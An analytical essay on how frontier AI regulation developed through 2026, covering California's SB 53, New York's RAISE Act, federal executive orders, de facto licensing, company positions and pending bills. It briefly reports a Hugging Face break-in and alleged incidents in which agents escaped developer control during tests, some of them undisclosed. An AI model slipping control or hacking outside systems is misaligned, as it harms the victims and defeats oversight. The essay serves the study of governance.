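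Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, so the law's strictness depends partly on the companies it regulates, whereas "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that outsiders help write the standards. The fine of $1 million per violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company subject to the main duties, which apply only above $500 million a year.

Newsom criticised SB 1047 for its size threshold, then signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, so his objection can't fully explain the veto. A poor threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure, because developers of wrongly included models only have to do some extra paperwork. But the bigger change was that the law he signed dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the general duty to prevent harm.

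### New York and Britain

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and put a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight.

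Both states probably took the figure of 10^26 from President Biden's executive order. Any debt to the 2023 paper is therefore second-hand.

In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the promise in softer terms in the King's Speech that July, then put off the bill, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the US government. The bill has still not become law. Britain hosted the first summit on frontier AI and hired several of the paper's authors, but its AI Security Institute still relies on companies' agreement to test their models.

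### Washington repeals, then returns

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the requirement for companies to report on their largest models. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

Republicans then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling, so SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

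The administration's position changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking skill to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

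Testing capabilities avoids the problem of outdated compute thresholds. But Anderljung and colleagues thought a company should be able to tell before training whether the rules would cover its model, which is difficult if the test is secret. The order also covers only hacking, one of the four dangers in the paper's definition.

Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawfare attributes the clause to a fear that voluntary review would become a licensing requirement, and reports that an earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

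*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order nevertheless builds what a compulsory system would need, because government tests could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The 2023 authors also wanted good tests to come before the strongest powers.

### Did the United States get licensing anyway?

Ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests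 (Fortune, 2026).

On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman said the government had asked for this instead of the open launch he had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider release.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called this a de facto, involuntary licensing regime, which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* came to the same conclusion. It acknowledges that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

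The label fits what happened to those two launches. For a few weeks, two leading companies could not sell their best models freely until officials were satisfied, which is what a deployment licence does. Whether the practice has become routine is harder to judge from two cases, especially when the government hasn't published its rules. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, but it was still secret when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that this was still so in mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

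This differs greatly from the licence based on agreed safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues described, and it leaves room for the political abuse they feared. For example, the Center for American Progress says that under secret rules, a president could let his own party's national committee use a new model before an election while denying it to his opponents. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be much easier to detect and challenge under a public licensing law with a right of appeal.

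### Why did disclosure pass when licensing did not?

Disclosure required little of the companies that could have blocked it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 made a version of that promise a legal duty. Companies have far more reason to fight licensing, because it would let an official delay a product worth billions of dollars.

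Legislators also knew too little to say what tests a licensed model should have to pass. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the essay discussed below that the form the risks would take wasn't clear in 2023 and 2024, and that a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the effort. Companies benefit from this argument, but "Frontier AI Regulation" made a similar one against premature rules, and the academic critics of licensing agreed that the tests weren't ready.

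American law was another obstacle. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a compulsory licensing system without authority from Congress, and he claimed none in his order. Export controls were available because Congress had already authorized them for a different purpose. A licensing statute would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, since some of what AI developers publish may count as protected speech.

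The last reason is political. From 2025 the White House treated regulation mainly as a handicap in competition with China, and according to Lawfare this was still the loudest objection to the draft of the June 2026 order. This reason doesn't explain why Europe's AI Act, which was complete before Trump returned to office, contains no licence for general-purpose models.

None of this contradicts the paper, which proposed licensing only if the danger grew. The fairer test is therefore what governments did in 2026, once models were breaking into other companies' computers.

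### How the companies moved

OpenAI has moved furthest from its 2023 position. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and in July five OpenAI staff and contractors co-authored the paper. In August 2024, the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025, when a Senate committee raised the idea of government approval before release, Altman said it would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

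His answers of 2023 and 2025 were both about the federal government, so he couldn't reconcile them by pointing out that a federal agency is different from a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI has accepted some binding rules by signing the European Code. In November 2026 its leaders also proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's capabilities, but the proposal had no enforcement mechanism.

The other employers' positions are less clear. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licensing for the most capable models in 2023, and Google objected to SB 1047. Microsoft, Google and Cohere all signed the European Code, but complying with an existing law is weak evidence that a company wants more laws.

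Anthropic, which employed none of the paper's authors, has instead moved toward supporting stronger regulation. In July 2024 it asked California to remove parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm had occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. It backed SB 53 in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 it wanted the federal government to be able to block a model's release.

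OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major personal donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI rules and campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate in February 2026.

### The calls for binding rules in 2026

Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were uncertain and was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may sell them. His proposal has five parts:

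- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or reverse a release if those tests showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.
- The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises and inspects.
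- Developers would have to meet strong security standards for their model weights.
- They would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed most of these measures in 2023. Outside testing is now compulsory, and the government's strongest power covers only the four listed risks. The list omits disinformation, one of the paper's four examples of a dangerous ability, and adds automated AI research.

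The power to block a release is close to a deployment licence but may not be the same. If the tests are inconclusive, a company that needs a licence must wait until it has satisfied the regulator, whereas under a power to block it can go ahead unless officials show that the risk is unacceptable. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a licence, but his wording about the government's authority is closer to a power to block. For a model whose dangers are hard to detect, this choice could matter more than the list of tests.

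He does not ask for development licences, but he says more aggressive measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. The reasoning follows the same steps as in 2023, from visibility to testing to stronger controls as the evidence of danger grows.

Anthropic has an interest in such a law. It can afford the tests, and a statute that bound its rivals would be better for it than a sudden order aimed at its own models. But the law would also give the government the power to stop Anthropic's main product. Amodei's acknowledgements also show how small this field remains. They include Allan Dafoe, who is also thanked in the 2023 paper; Cuéllar; and Jason Matheny, who told senators in 2023 that a licensing regime was needed.

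Congress had dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several would go beyond disclosure, and some would limit the states in return for a national standard.

Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to include rules on containing models.

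A bipartisan bill prompted by the same incident would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department would use this power after a danger had appeared, and a shutdown order would do little to stop a model whose weights were already public.

A Senate draft, which *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September, comes closest to Amodei's proposal. It would override state AI laws, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and let the government block unsafe models. A state legislator might reasonably fear losing California's SB 53 in exchange for a federal power that an administration friendly to AI companies would never use.

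The November elections made some federal action more likely. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 in the Senate. The law firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in January. These majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas on their own, but most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. A licensing law would therefore still need substantial Republican support.

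### Older laws in the meantime

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices, and on the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta therefore did not need a law about frontier models.

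Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If he is right, a subpoena revealed about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. That would support the view in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulators need a way to learn what companies don't volunteer. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has been transparent and has strengthened its safeguards.

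The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be at most $400,000, but the state could count violations differently. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. The state's more important request is for a court order changing how the company works. A judge who granted it would be setting safety requirements for one developer, after the incidents and without a regulator's technical staff.

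The Federal Trade Commission is using similar powers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can learn a lot this way, but its case depends largely on whether a company treated its customers unfairly or misled them.

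Cases about deception also give companies a reason to avoid making safety promises, because a company that breaks a promise to test its models carefully is easier to sue than one that promised nothing. WilmerHale now advises its clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Lawyers will keep giving that advice until the law requires the same precautions of every frontier developer.
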